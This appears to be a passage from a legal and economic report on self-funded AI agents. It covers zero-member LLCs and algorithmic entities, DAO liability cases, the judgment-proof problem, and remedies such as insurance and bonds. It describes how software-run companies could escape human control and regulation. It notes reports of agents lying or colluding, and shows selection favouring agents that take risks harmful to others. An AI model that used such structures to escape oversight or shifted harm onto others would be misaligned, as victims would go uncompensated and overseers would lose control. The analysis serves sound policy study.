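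Solana Compass also notes that the agent has been silent on X since January 2026. It may have lost its account, or its program may have stopped. The token doesn't show which happened, because it stays on the blockchain and people can trade it whether or not the agent exists. The deletion rule wouldn't have removed the agent, since it applies to agents that never reach $500,000, and this one passed that mark in its first days.

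Other agent tokens also collapsed. The Motley Fool's *An AI Agent Token Once Worth $2.4 Billion Is Now Worth Almost* (2026) reports that on 4 August 2026 the founder of ai16z, the project behind the ElizaOS framework, told his investors to sell and declared the token dead. SPORE held up somewhat longer than its lowest prices suggest. Solana Compass' 50-day and 100-day averages imply that all SPORE tokens were worth about $300,000 on average between late August and early October, more than seven months after the agent's last post.

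## A company with no human members: the zero-member LLC

An agent with a wallet can pay rent, but it can't sign a lease. Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop, and sami, an OpenLife agent, couldn't register on freelance sites under its own name. A company can sign a lease and register under its own name because the law treats it as a person that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) that existing American law lets a founder form a company, put software in charge of it and leave, so that no human owns or manages it.

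Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, agreed in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that software could control a company, and thought human survival might depend on recognising the danger. Matthew Scherer, another lawyer, doubted that courts would let such a company exist.

### From founder to software

Bayern's construction uses the limited liability company, or LLC. An LLC has members instead of shareholders and takes most of its internal rules from a private contract, the operating agreement. Contracts often depend on something outside them, such as a published price, and an operating agreement can depend on the output of a program in the same way. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

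1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement under which the company acts as the software determines, within any limits the agreement sets.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any equipment it runs on, to the company.
4. The founder withdraws, and the company has no members left.

The software remains property owned by the company. When the software chooses to buy storage space, the operating agreement makes that the company's choice, and the company becomes a party to the contract.

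The software doesn't have to be very capable. Bayern's example is a program that brokers cloud storage. A company that ignored a lawsuit would lose it by default, so before leaving, the founder could hire a lawyer with authority only to defend the company in court.

Few people would give away a profitable business, but Bayern expects some to do it for the technical challenge or to get a cheaper service. A network of vending machines, for example, could charge less if no owner expected a profit. He compares such a business to a nonprofit that needs little supervision.

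### Ninety days without a member

An LLC can lose its last member by accident. Bayern gives the example of a family company whose surviving parent dies, after which the children have thirty days to decide whether to join. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a 2006 model law that several states have adopted, a company by default dissolves only after 90 consecutive days without members.

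The model law also lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change. The list includes a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud, oppression or illegality, but not the 90-day rule. Bayern concludes that the founder can remove the deadline by writing a different rule into the agreement. He admits that the drafters may have omitted the 90-day rule by mistake. However, a later official comment, which Bayern quotes in 2019, describes everything in the dissolution section as a default rule, except dissolution by a court or the state.

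Some state laws go further. Virginia lets an LLC start without members and sets no default deadline for finding a new member after the last one leaves. One such state would be enough, because American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal management.

LoPucki finds Bayern's reading of the 90-day rule questionable but accepts another version of the plan. The founder forms two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company then has a member, so the 90-day rule never applies. Delaware's corporation law stops a subsidiary from voting its shares in its parent, but Bayern notes that LLC laws usually contain no such rule. In a third version, the company keeps human members, but the agreement requires so many of them to consent to any change that they can rarely act.

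### Would a court accept it?

*Algorithmic entities* (LoPucki, 2018) claimed that legal scholars agreed anyone could legally put an algorithm in control of a company. But Scherer had published objections the year before, and he developed them in a 2019 article, *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, which Bayern quotes at length.

Scherer's main argument is that a company without members stops being an LLC, because New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law describes situations in which a company without members doesn't dissolve.

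Scherer also notes that the model law requires an LLC to be managed either by its members or by managers. Bayern replies that this requirement excludes no company, because the law defines any company that isn't manager-managed as member-managed. Scherer reads the words "him or her" in New York's rules for managers as a sign that legislators had humans in mind. Bayern answers that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and that laws often use such pronouns loosely.

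Bayern's reading of the wording is more convincing, but his examples show only that legislators accept companies that temporarily have no members. Virginia's rule, for instance, helps people who form companies in advance and add members later. The model law's mandatory protections also suggest that its drafters assumed a company would normally have members. Only a member can ask a court to dissolve a company for fraud or oppression, so nobody can use this protection if there are no members.

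Scherer's broader objection is that courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern answers with a hypothetical in which a robot's company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company and sue. Bayern asks what wrong the neighbours have suffered, and whether the seller should get the house back and also keep the money. He adds that lawyers once found it strange for a company to have only one owner.

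The story shows why a court would hesitate to undo past sales, but not that it would have to let the company continue. A judge could leave the purchase alone and order the company to sell the house, pay its debts and close. Deciding who gets the remaining money would be odd, since there are no members to receive it. Even after such an order, the LLC would still legally exist while someone settled its affairs, which can take years.

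Bayern also describes the objection, suggested by the work of his Florida State colleague Lauren Scholz, that an agreement leaving every decision to a program may be too vague for a court to enforce. He replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make this one as precise as necessary.

### The founder who leaves

When an LLC has no members, the only person left who might want limited liability is the founder, and Bayern doubts that the founder gets much protection. Members aren't liable merely because they are members, but anyone can be liable for their own negligence. A founder who releases a dangerous program may therefore have to pay for the damage, whether or not there is an LLC. He concludes that a selfish developer has little reason to form such an LLC.

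LoPucki lists avoiding liability among the reasons people would create companies with no human members. A founder might give the software running the company a general goal, such as earning as much as possible, and let it choose the means. If the software then committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it. They could still charge the founder with recklessness, which LoPucki treats as a lesser offence.

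These views mostly concern different kinds of liability. Bayern writes about compensation for careless harm, which doesn't require intent, while LoPucki's example is a crime that requires it. But LoPucki also argues that intelligent programs act unpredictably, so in many cases nobody would be responsible for what they do. That unpredictability matters for compensation too, because a founder is usually negligent only if the harm was foreseeable. Each new report of agents lying or colluding makes such harm easier to foresee, which weakens the founder's defence.

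### Why LoPucki expects them to prosper

LoPucki counts a company as an algorithmic entity only if software makes its decisions without human participation and its human creator can no longer modify the software. He calls such companies inevitable because he sees three advantages over businesses that people control: they react faster, they don't lose knowledge when staff leave, and nobody can meaningfully punish them.

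The first two advantages come from the software, so a company with human owners can have them too. Luna, for example, works around the clock in a shop that Andon Labs owns. Only the freedom from punishment comes from removing people. LoPucki therefore expects companies without people to do best in crime, where the threat of prison restrains human competitors.

Bayern argued that these companies add little danger, since software can already do almost anything through one willing human. LoPucki replies that nearly every human has limits. A human manager can go to prison or lose friends, and can't copy themselves to run a second company. The office shop in San Francisco gives this view some support. An Anthropic employee stopped Claudius from signing an illegal onion contract, and a company without people would have nobody to do that unless it hired someone.

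However, LoPucki assumes that software has no scruples unless someone programs them in, directly or indirectly. Training can instil some. In CoffeeBench, for example, the roaster that ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 made none of the inflated trades that other models accepted. LoPucki also thought in 2018 that software might already be able to earn a living, because programs could beat people at chess and Go. Most agents that have since tried to live on their earnings have failed, so the prediction that their companies would prosper is still untested.

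### States that sell companies

LoPucki doesn't expect legislators to stop algorithmic entities, because governments earn money by registering companies. A business can register almost anywhere, operate almost anywhere else, and keep the company law of the place where it registered. In the mid-2000s, company fees and taxes supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's budget. A state that adds restrictions risks losing this income to one that doesn't. When Bayern wrote that legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws if they disliked his idea, LoPucki answered that founders would buy their companies elsewhere.

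To test Delaware's rules, LoPucki registered BA 230 Corporation, whose founding document replaces the board of directors with an LLC. The state accepted it, which shows that the registry will approve a corporation without human directors, but not that a court would enforce the arrangement. LoPucki doesn't report that software ever ran the company. In 2019, Bayern wrote that courts would still have to decide how to treat such structures once they existed in practice.

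LoPucki found the law less permissive in eight places outside the United States. All eight required a company to have a member or shareholder from the start, though another company could fill the role. Six also required a human to hold some office. He thinks this person could just follow the software's instructions in most of those six, but not in Switzerland or China. All but Japan and China had some way for companies to move their registration in or out.

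A ban in one country would therefore have a limited effect. If ten jurisdictions each had a 90 percent chance of banning algorithmic entities, an average of one would still allow them. If the decisions were independent, the chance that all ten would adopt the ban would be about 35 percent. Closing one company also would not affect a copy registered elsewhere. LoPucki thinks an effective response would need direct regulation of advanced AI, a ban on software control of companies, disclosure of every company's real owners, and quick international tracing of money.

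LoPucki was too pessimistic about disclosure, at least for a while. He cited an estimate that a federal disclosure bill had a 1 percent chance of passing, but Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which removed most of the law's effect on the companies he was worried about.

His claim that governments couldn't end algorithmic entities also depends on his stated but undefended assumption that governments will fail to regulate the software itself. He acknowledges that a government can seize any property a company has within its borders, wherever the company is registered. Today's agents also rent their models and servers from other businesses, which a government can regulate. A company still needs those suppliers after it changes its registration.

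### Forms that legislators have created

Some governments have written laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are groups that manage a project through blockchain code and votes by token holders. Courts have treated some unregistered DAOs as partnerships, whose partners can be personally liable, so many DAOs want a legal form that protects their members.

Wyoming created a special kind of LLC for DAOs in 2021. The original law let a company declare itself "algorithmically managed" if someone could update its code. Since a 2022 amendment, the members must manage the company, either alone or together with the code. The company must have at least one member, and it dissolves if it takes no action for a year. An agent could avoid that deadline by continuing to trade, but only while it had money.

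In 2024, Wyoming added the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, which needs at least 100 members who share a nonprofit purpose. It may run a business and pay people for work, but it can't distribute profits as dividends. The Marshall Islands passed a DAO law in 2022 that adapts the LLC for organisations that make decisions through code.

Trusts and foundations are older ways to set money aside for a purpose. Andy Ayrey mentioned a trust for Truth Terminal's money, but the bot couldn't be the trustee because software isn't a legal person. A company controlled by software might be able to serve as trustee. Only humans can sit on the board of a Swiss foundation, according to a passage LoPucki quotes.

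| Form | Who must be named | Who is liable | Can software manage it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-member LLC, as Bayern reads the law | An agent who receives legal papers | The company, and the founder for negligence | Yes |
| Wyoming DAO company | An agent who receives legal papers | The company | Together with members |
| Wyoming nonprofit association | Nobody publicly, but it needs 100 members | The association | Code can carry out members' decisions |
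| Marshall Islands DAO company | A local agent and the largest members | The company | Code can share in management |
| Trust | A trustee | The trust's assets, and the trustee for its own faults | No |
| Swiss foundation | A human board | The foundation | No |

The DAO laws assume that people stay involved. They let members use code to make decisions together, which is different from leaving a company to an agent that writes its own plans. But they show that legislators are willing to let code take part in running a company, which weakens Scherer's claim that courts would find the idea absurd.

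### Laws against AI personhood

Other legislators have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, objects and parts of the environment. Utah's 2024 law forbids state and local government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

These laws may not affect Bayern's construction, because it does not require anyone to recognise software as a person. The company is the legal person, and the software only determines what the company does. A judge in Utah could agree that the software has no rights and still enforce the company's contract. The judge might instead decide that the arrangement in effect gives software personhood, but would have to go beyond the wording of the law to do so.

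House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would deny AI personhood, bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers, and make their owners and developers responsible for harm. This would largely prevent AI systems from running companies formed in Ohio. LoPucki's problem would remain for a company formed in another state, because Ohio's courts would normally apply that state's law to its internal management.

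### What a company changes for selection

A company could make it easier for an agent to borrow, because the company can sign a loan agreement and pledge its property. This would help agents that have to wait for their customers to pay.

A company can also outlast its founder's interest or money. The money in an ordinary agent's wallet can pass to the deployer's heirs or creditors. But once a company owns the money and the founder has withdrawn, the founder's creditors normally can't claim that money if the founder later goes bankrupt. The agent then lasts longer for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

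Forming a company costs little. LoPucki reports that Arizona charged $50 to file an ordinary LLC, and that Delaware would form a company within an hour for $1,000. If each copy of an agent gets its own company, a $50 fee adds about 8 percent to the cost of starting a copy with $600, but doubles the cost of starting one with $50. The fee therefore favours agents that make a few well-funded copies over those that make many poorly funded ones.

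Separate companies also protect an agent's relatives from its losses. Suppose ten related agents each have $1,000 and use a shortcut that earns each $200 a year. During the year, the shortcut leads one of them to cause $5,000 of damage.

| | One company for all ten | Ten separate companies |
|---|---|---|
| Money before the claim | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Paid to the injured person | $5,000 | $1,200 |
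| Money left | $7,000 | $10,800 |
| Agents still running | 10 | 9 |

In a single company, the shortcut costs the group $3,000, so whoever writes the prompts has a reason to remove it. With separate companies, the group gains $800. Nine agents survive with more money than before, and the shortcut spreads if richer agents get copied more often.

A court can sometimes ignore the separation between companies, for instance when the same person controls them all and treats their money as one fund. LoPucki thinks this would be harder when copies of a program run the companies, since no single person controls them all. But a judge might treat ten companies that run the same software as one business, and nobody knows which view courts would accept.

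Bayern proposed a bargain that would limit some of these advantages. A state could let software-run companies exist on condition that they pay an annual fee, provide an electronic address for lawsuits, and pay any court judgment to keep operating. The last condition would make some harmful behaviour cost the company money when it otherwise would not. It would change little in the example above, however, because the agent that caused the damage had already lost everything.

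## Who pays when an agent cannot: the DAO lawsuits and the judgment-proof problem

Most agents with wallets don't operate through a company. If such an agent causes more damage than its balance can cover, a court has to decide which people, if any, owe the rest. Courts don't seem to have faced this question for a self-funded agent yet. The closest cases are three California lawsuits against DAOs that ran on code, held money in wallets and had never registered as legal entities.

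### Ooki DAO: a defendant that never came to court

The bZx Protocol was a set of programs that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. An ordinary LLC called bZeroX ran it from 2019 and held administrator keys that let the company change the code, pause trading and move users' funds. In August 2021 the founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on what to do with the keys. Kistner said on a public call that if regulators asked for compliance, there would be nothing the founders could do, because "we've given it all to the community".

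The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, settled with the company and its founders in 2022 and then sued the DAO. It accused the DAO of running an illegal trading platform, acting as a broker without registering, and not verifying its customers' identities. It named no token holder as a defendant. The DAO had no office, so the CFTC served the lawsuit through the DAO's chat box and online forum, as Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) describes, but the DAO never replied.

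In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled by default, so it took the CFTC's account of the facts as true. The law the CFTC enforces applies to any "person", which includes associations. Judge William Orrick had already decided that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, so the law covered it. He didn't decide whether it was a partnership. Under the CFTC's test for membership, quoted in Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem*, a holder who votes their tokens has voluntarily joined the group.

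Orrick imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered the DAO to stop. The judgment is against the DAO and doesn't require any token holder to pay. The order to take down the website probably mattered more. According to the CFTC (2023), it also binds the companies that host the site or register its address. Orrick thought this might be the only way to give his ban any effect. An agent's model provider and server host are similar targets, since they have names and addresses even if the agent doesn't.

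### Sarcuni: partners by accident

A civil penalty doesn't compensate users, and some of the DAO's users had lost about $55 million in a hack. In November 2021 a developer opened a Word document attached to an email. Software hidden in it gave a hacker the developer's private key, which controlled users' money on two of the three blockchains the service ran on. The DAO voted for a compensation plan that gave some victims "debt tokens", to be bought back gradually. According to the victims' complaint, full repayment would take thousands of years.

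Nineteen users who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence. The defendants were the DAO, its successor, both founders, two of the founders' companies and two investors, Hashed International and AGE Crypto. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Southern District of California let most of the case proceed.

California law doesn't normally make people pay for purely financial losses they cause through carelessness. It makes an exception when the two sides have a special relationship, and the court found such a relationship here. The users had entrusted money to the service, which had promised it was safe, and hackers had already robbed the service three times in 2020. The terms of use didn't protect the defendants either, because the link to the terms was in small print at the bottom of the page, below at least 18 other links.

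The court then had to decide who made up the DAO. Under California law, people who run a business for profit together as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to be, unless they have formed a company or another legal entity. Holders of the DAO's BZRX token could propose and vote on decisions, including whether to divide the treasury among themselves. The court thought this was enough to make a partnership plausible, and it treated all token holders as partners.

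Partners are jointly and severally liable, so an injured person can demand the whole amount from any one of them. California generally makes creditors go after the partnership's own money first. If that runs out, a rich investor may have to pay the rest and then try to collect the other partners' shares of the debt from thousands of anonymous holders. The founders called this a radical expansion of partnership law. The court replied that the founders had chosen not to register a company with limited liability, and it quoted Kistner's remark about regulators.

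The court dismissed the claims against both of the founders' companies because the complaint didn't show that they had been partners. Bean also left the case, on other grounds. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* warns against reading too much into the order, since at this stage a court has to accept the plaintiffs' version of the facts.

If every token holder is a partner, some victims could owe money to the others, because the compensation plan gave new BZRX tokens to victims who had lost theirs.

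### Lido: the claim to be only software

Lido is a much larger business. People who help confirm transactions on Ethereum earn rewards, but they must deposit some of its currency, ether, as a guarantee of good conduct. Lido pools customers' ether for these deposits. It held more than $30 billion worth, according to the complaint, and kept about $50 million a year in fees. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 of Lido's LDO tokens on an exchange in spring 2023, sold them at a loss in June, and sued Lido DAO and four venture capital investors, arguing that LDO was a security that Lido should have registered. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) notes, he didn't claim to have bought his tokens from any of the defendants.

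Lido DAO didn't appear in court, but a company called Dolphin CL appeared "with respect to" it and argued that Lido was autonomous software that nobody managed, so there was nobody to sue. Dolphin described the token holders' votes as mere polls. But Goverland reproduces a proposal to those same token holders to pay Dolphin and its lawyers 200,000 DAI, a dollar stablecoin, for making the case.

The judge rejected this argument. Chhabria (2024), in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, noted that Lido allegedly had a treasury, more than 70 employees and a system for making decisions by vote, which suggested that people ran it. He ruled that Samuels had plausibly described a partnership, and that three of the investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, might belong to it because they had taken part in governance or planned to. Dragonfly, for instance, had used its tokens to vote for a proposal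 to sell it more tokens.

Chhabria dismissed the fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels alleged that it had bought tokens but not that it had taken part in governance or intended to. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* wrongly lists it among the partners. The article also treats the other three as proven partners, although Chhabria had decided only that Samuels could try to prove they were.

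Chhabria was more cautious than the court in *Sarcuni* about who the partners were. He thought later evidence might narrow the group to the founders or widen it to everyone who held a token. That evidence may never reach a court. The latest entry on Law360's page for *Samuels v. Lido DAO et al* is from January 2025, when a law firm asked to help lead the case for the investors. Neither order made anyone pay or established that any investor was in fact a partner.

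### Agents with token holders, and agents with none

The reasoning in these cases would also apply to an agent whose token holders vote on what it does and can pay themselves from its wallet. Calling the agent autonomous wouldn't help them much, since that argument didn't work for Lido's defenders. The Spore.fun holders who voted on the traits of an agent's offspring are in a fairly similar position, although voting on traits isn't the same as sharing profits.

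Most agent tokens give their holders neither a vote nor any income. People who buy them look more like Robot Ventures, and a court following Chhabria would probably not hold them liable as partners. An investor who watches an agent closely and votes to stop a dangerous practice risks that liability, while one who ignores the agent and waits for the price to rise does not. The Lido ruling discourages the monitoring that was supposed to make backers useful.

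When an agent has no token holders, its deployers may still be liable under partnership law. Two friends who launch a trading agent and split the profits are probably partners, even if they don't think of themselves as partners. A single deployer who keeps the profits is a sole proprietor and owes the debts personally.

The cases offer much less help when the deployer has given up the key and takes no income. A partnership needs at least two people who run a business together, and here nobody runs it. Dolphin's description of Lido, which was implausible for an organisation with 70 employees, would roughly fit such an agent. A court would have to ask whether releasing the agent was negligent, or whether someone had sold a defective product. Qu and colleagues expect these questions to get harder as the agent changes its strategies and produces offspring, because its behaviour may then have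 little to do with what anyone designed. Even if the court finds the person responsible, that person may have no money.

### Why poor defendants take too little care

A person is judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay the damages a court may order. The main point of the economist Steven Shavell's "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) is that this affects behaviour before an accident as well as compensation afterwards.

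Suppose someone spends x on precautions, and the chance of an accident is then p(x). The accident does harm h, and the person has assets y. The best choice for everyone together minimises

x + p(x) × h

but a person who must pay for all the harm they cause, as far as their money goes, minimises

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

An agent with $100 could run a check that costs $30 and lowers the chance of a $10,000 accident from 1 percent to half a percent. The check would save other people $50 on average, but it would save the agent only 50 cents because the agent can lose at most $100. The agent therefore skips the check.

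The problem is milder when the law holds people liable only if they were careless. Someone who takes the required precautions then owes nothing, so even a fairly poor defendant may find them worth taking, though this incentive fails below some level of wealth. Shavell also showed that judgment-proof people take up dangerous activities too readily and buy too little liability insurance. Much of the premium would cover losses that other people would otherwise bear.

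Randolph Beard added a refinement in 1990 that fits agents well, because an agent pays for precautions out of the same wallet it would lose after an accident. If the accident happens anyway, the precautions have cost the agent nothing, since that money would have gone to the victims. This makes care cheaper for the agent, but only very slightly when accidents are rare.

### Risk-taking with other people's money

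In "Theory of the Firm" (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling described a related problem that affects lenders instead of accident victims. An owner with limited liability keeps the profits when a gamble succeeds, while the lender bears much of the loss when it fails, so borrowing makes the owner more willing to gamble.

Suppose an owner borrows $100 at no interest. A safe project returns $120, which leaves the owner $20 after repaying the loan. A risky project returns $200 half the time and nothing otherwise, for a lower average of $100. But the owner makes $100 when it succeeds and loses nothing when it fails, for an average of $50. The lender gets back only $50 on average.

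A sensible lender would anticipate this and could demand $200 if the project succeeds, which would leave the owner with nothing. The owner would do better to accept terms that rule out the gamble and let the lender inspect the books, and so keep the $20. Jensen and Meckling concluded that owners usually bear the cost of the temptation to gamble themselves, because lenders charge for it in advance.

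Strangers harmed in an accident never agreed to deal with the agent, so they couldn't set a price or ask for safeguards. A client asked to pay in advance can partly protect themselves by refusing to pay until the work arrives.

### A safe plan and a risky plan

Both arguments apply, for example, to an agent that has $100 and can choose between two plans. The safe plan earns $5. The risky plan has a 99 percent chance of earning $20 and a 1 percent chance of causing $10,000 of harm.

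| Average result | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $5 | $19.80 |
| Harm to everyone affected | 0 | $100 |
| Value to society | $5 | −$80.20 |
| What the agent loses through the harm | 0 | $1 |
| Value to the agent | $5 | $18.80 |

An agent that maximises its expected balance chooses the risky plan, although the plan does five times as much harm as good. It would prefer the safe plan only if it stood to lose a large enough amount L. If q is the chance of harm, r the risky profit and s the safe profit, the two plans are equally attractive when

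L = ((1 − q) × r − s) / q = (19.80 − 5) / 0.01 = $1,480

So the agent doesn't need to have the full $10,000 at stake to behave well, but it needs almost fifteen times what it has.

An agent must have far more at stake before it will guard against rare disasters. If the harm becomes ten times rarer and ten times larger, the average harm is still $100, but the agent must now stand to lose $14,980 before it prefers safety. A deposit large enough to prevent ordinary carelessness may therefore be too small to stop an agent from risking an unlikely catastrophe.

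### How selection spreads the risky plan

The agent in this example weighs its options, but selection can produce the same result among agents that never consider risk. Suppose 100 agents have a prompt that leads them to use the safe plan, and another 100 have one that leads them to use the risky plan. Each starts with $100. The safe plan now earns 5 percent of an agent's balance per period. The risky plan earns 20 percent but still has a 1 percent chance of doing $10,000 of harm. An agent that does harm loses its whole balance and stops operating.

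| After ten periods | Safe group | Risky group |
|---|---|---|
| Agents still running | 100 | about 90 |
| Total wealth, from $10,000 | $16,300 | $56,000 |
| Accidents | 0 | about 10 |
| Harm | 0 | $95,600 |
| Money that victims can take from the wallets | 0 | $2,400 |

The risky group has increased its wealth by a factor of 5.6 on average, compared with 1.6 for the safe group, and now holds more than three quarters of all the money. Its victims have recovered less than 3 percent of their losses. None of these agents intended harm or knew that their victims would go unpaid.

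If each surviving agent gets one copy, regardless of its balance, the safe prompt slowly becomes more common because none of its agents fail. The risky prompt spreads if richer agents make more copies, as they would when they have to pay for the copies themselves.

Risky agents also don't become more careful as they grow richer. An agent that succeeds every time has more than $1,480 after 15 periods, but by then the risky plan earns it about $300 a period, so it would have to stand to lose more than before to become careful.

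The table also assumes that accidents happen independently, but agents that share a model and a prompt may all make the same mistake in the same week. In the extreme case, the risky group has a 10 percent chance of being wiped out entirely within ten periods. The other 90 percent of the time, it has no accidents and multiplies its wealth by 6.2, so an observer would usually see only a very successful strategy.

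### An empty wallet is not a legal shield

An injured person can go unpaid because the agent has no money, or because the law protects the people behind it. These problems often occur together, but they have different solutions.

| | Law protects the owner | Law doesn't protect the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can pay | The agent's money covers the harm | The agent's money covers the harm |
| Agent can't pay | The victim bears the rest | The owner pays, if the victim can find one with money |

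A company with large assets can pay its victims in full even though its shareholders have limited liability. Abolishing limited liability would not give an agent more money to pay its victims, so it would help only when the victim can find an owner who has money. An anonymous deployer has no legal shield but may still be safer from lawsuits than the shareholders of a registered company, whose assets a court can locate.

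### Making deployers pay

Making deployers liable addresses the bottom right of the table. If the deployer of the agent with $100 has $5,000 in savings and would lose them if the agent caused an accident, the deployer has a good reason to choose the safe plan. A deployer who has to pay for accidents also won't want more copies of a prompt that causes them.

Liability deters only deployers who have something to lose and whom a court can reach. Qu and colleagues doubt that it would stop people who launch agents as experiments, for ideological reasons, or with bad intentions, especially when launching one is cheap. It also comes too late for deployers who have already given up control of an agent, since they can take precautions only before releasing it.

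They propose letting courts freeze or seize an agent's money and keeping anyone who substantially enables the agent or benefits from it liable, especially when legally required safeguards are missing. This could reach a company that rents servers to agents, since it can be located and has money. But the company can't examine everything its customers do. If it had to pay for the harm its worst customers caused, it would probably raise prices for all customers or refuse to serve agents.

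### Capital, insurance and bonds

A minimum capital rule would forbid an agent to operate unless it had, say, $1,480. In the example, this is enough to make the agent choose the safe plan, as long as its profits don't grow with its wealth. Shavell discussed such rules again in a 2005 article and wrote that their main drawback is excluding people who are poor but careful. The OpenLife agents, with $600 each, couldn't have started under this rule. An agent could also meet the requirement on its first day and then spend the money, so someone would have to keep checking its balance.

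Compulsory insurance pays victims in full and needs much less money up front. If the insurer can see which plan the agent follows, it charges nothing for the safe plan and $100 a period for the risky one, leaving aside its own costs. The risky plan earns less than $20, so the agent chooses the safe one.

If the insurer can't tell which plan an agent follows, insurance makes the problem slightly worse. Suppose one agent in ten follows the risky plan and the insurer charges everyone $10. The safe agents lose $5 a period while the risky ones make $9.80. The risky plan's advantage rises from $13.80 to $14.80, because an insured agent no longer loses its $100 after an accident. The safe agents go bankrupt first, so the premium has to rise. Shavell also concluded that compulsory insurance improves care if insurers can observe it and can weaken care if they can't.

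Insurers might be able to observe an agent better than they can observe a driver, since they could read its prompt and records. But they have little experience of how often agents cause harm, and a flaw in one popular model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

A bond is money that the agent deposits with someone else, who pays it out if the agent does harm. Unlike minimum capital, it can't disappear before the victim wins in court. Ethereum already uses bonds on a large scale. The people who confirm its transactions must each deposit at least 32 ether, which they can lose if they approve false transactions. That deposit was worth more than $99,000 when Chhabria described the system in November 2024.

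That bond works because the software can detect many violations. It can't detect when an agent gives bad medical advice, so a bond for general harm needs a judge or an arbitrator. Bonds are also expensive for small agents. If money can earn 5 percent a period, locking up $1,480 costs $74 a period, far more than the $5 the safe plan makes.

### Giving agents property and duties

In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving some future AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They have in mind systems that make long-term plans and have goals that people don't share. Without legal rights, they argue, such a system has little to gain from peace, because people can switch it off or take whatever it has. Each side is therefore tempted to disable the other first. The rights are meant to let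 both sides profit from many small trades over a long time.

Suppose trade is worth $10 a period to an AI system, and after each period there is a 95 percent chance that another will follow. Continuing to trade is then worth $10 / 0.05 = $200, so an attack that would gain the system $50 once and end all trade isn't worthwhile. If people could confiscate its earnings, the attack would be more attractive.

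A system that can own property and sue can also be liable for damages. Victims could then sue the agent even if no human was still behind it, and paying damages would lower its balance, so selection would start to act against harmful behaviour. But an agent with $100 can lose only $100, whether or not it is a legal person, so selection would act against harm only up to the amount in the agent's wallet.

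Giving agents rights could even make things worse if deployers used agents with little money to do their dangerous work. Qu and colleagues warn that full legal personality could shield deployers from liability in this way. They suggest a limited form in which victims could sue the agent, a court could fine or stop it, and the law would require it to carry insurance or post a bond. The agent would then have more at stake than its balance, but the difficulties with insurance and bonds would remain.

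### The law in 2026

California has adopted part of the first remedy. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, people who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue in their defense that the system acted autonomously. The deployer of a self-funded agent therefore loses the most obvious excuse, but can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. LoPucki expected this kind of unpredictability to protect the founders of software-run companies. AB 316 also doesn't require deployers to have money or insurance.

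The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Courts must consider that a product may keep learning after it is sold, and they can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove one. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can usually sue an importer or another business in the supply chain.

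The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses. It therefore does not cover a client who pays an agent for work and gets nothing, or a competitor harmed by price-fixing. It also exempts free and open-source software not supplied as part of a business, so a hobbyist who publishes an agent's code for free may not count as a manufacturer.

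A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who have to prove fault. Under the European Commission's 2022 proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims with purely financial losses must now rely on the ordinary law of each member state.

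The Product Liability Directive allows, but does not require, member states to compensate victims from a special fund when every liable business is insolvent or has ceased to exist, or when no business is liable. The fund should preferably not be financed by taxpayers. If the companies that sell models and servers to agents financed it, it would compensate victims even when the deployer had vanished. But unless riskier agents paid more into the fund, selection would still favour the risky plan.

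## The dispute over whether market selection makes AI agents dangerous

Liability, insurance and bonds would matter less if markets tended to favour harmless agents anyway. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, argues that competition will instead favour AI agents that act against human interests. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer that people decide which AI systems to keep, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Neither side was writing mainly about agents that cover their own costs, and an agent's control of money weakens only parts of the breeder argument.

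### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. From this he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

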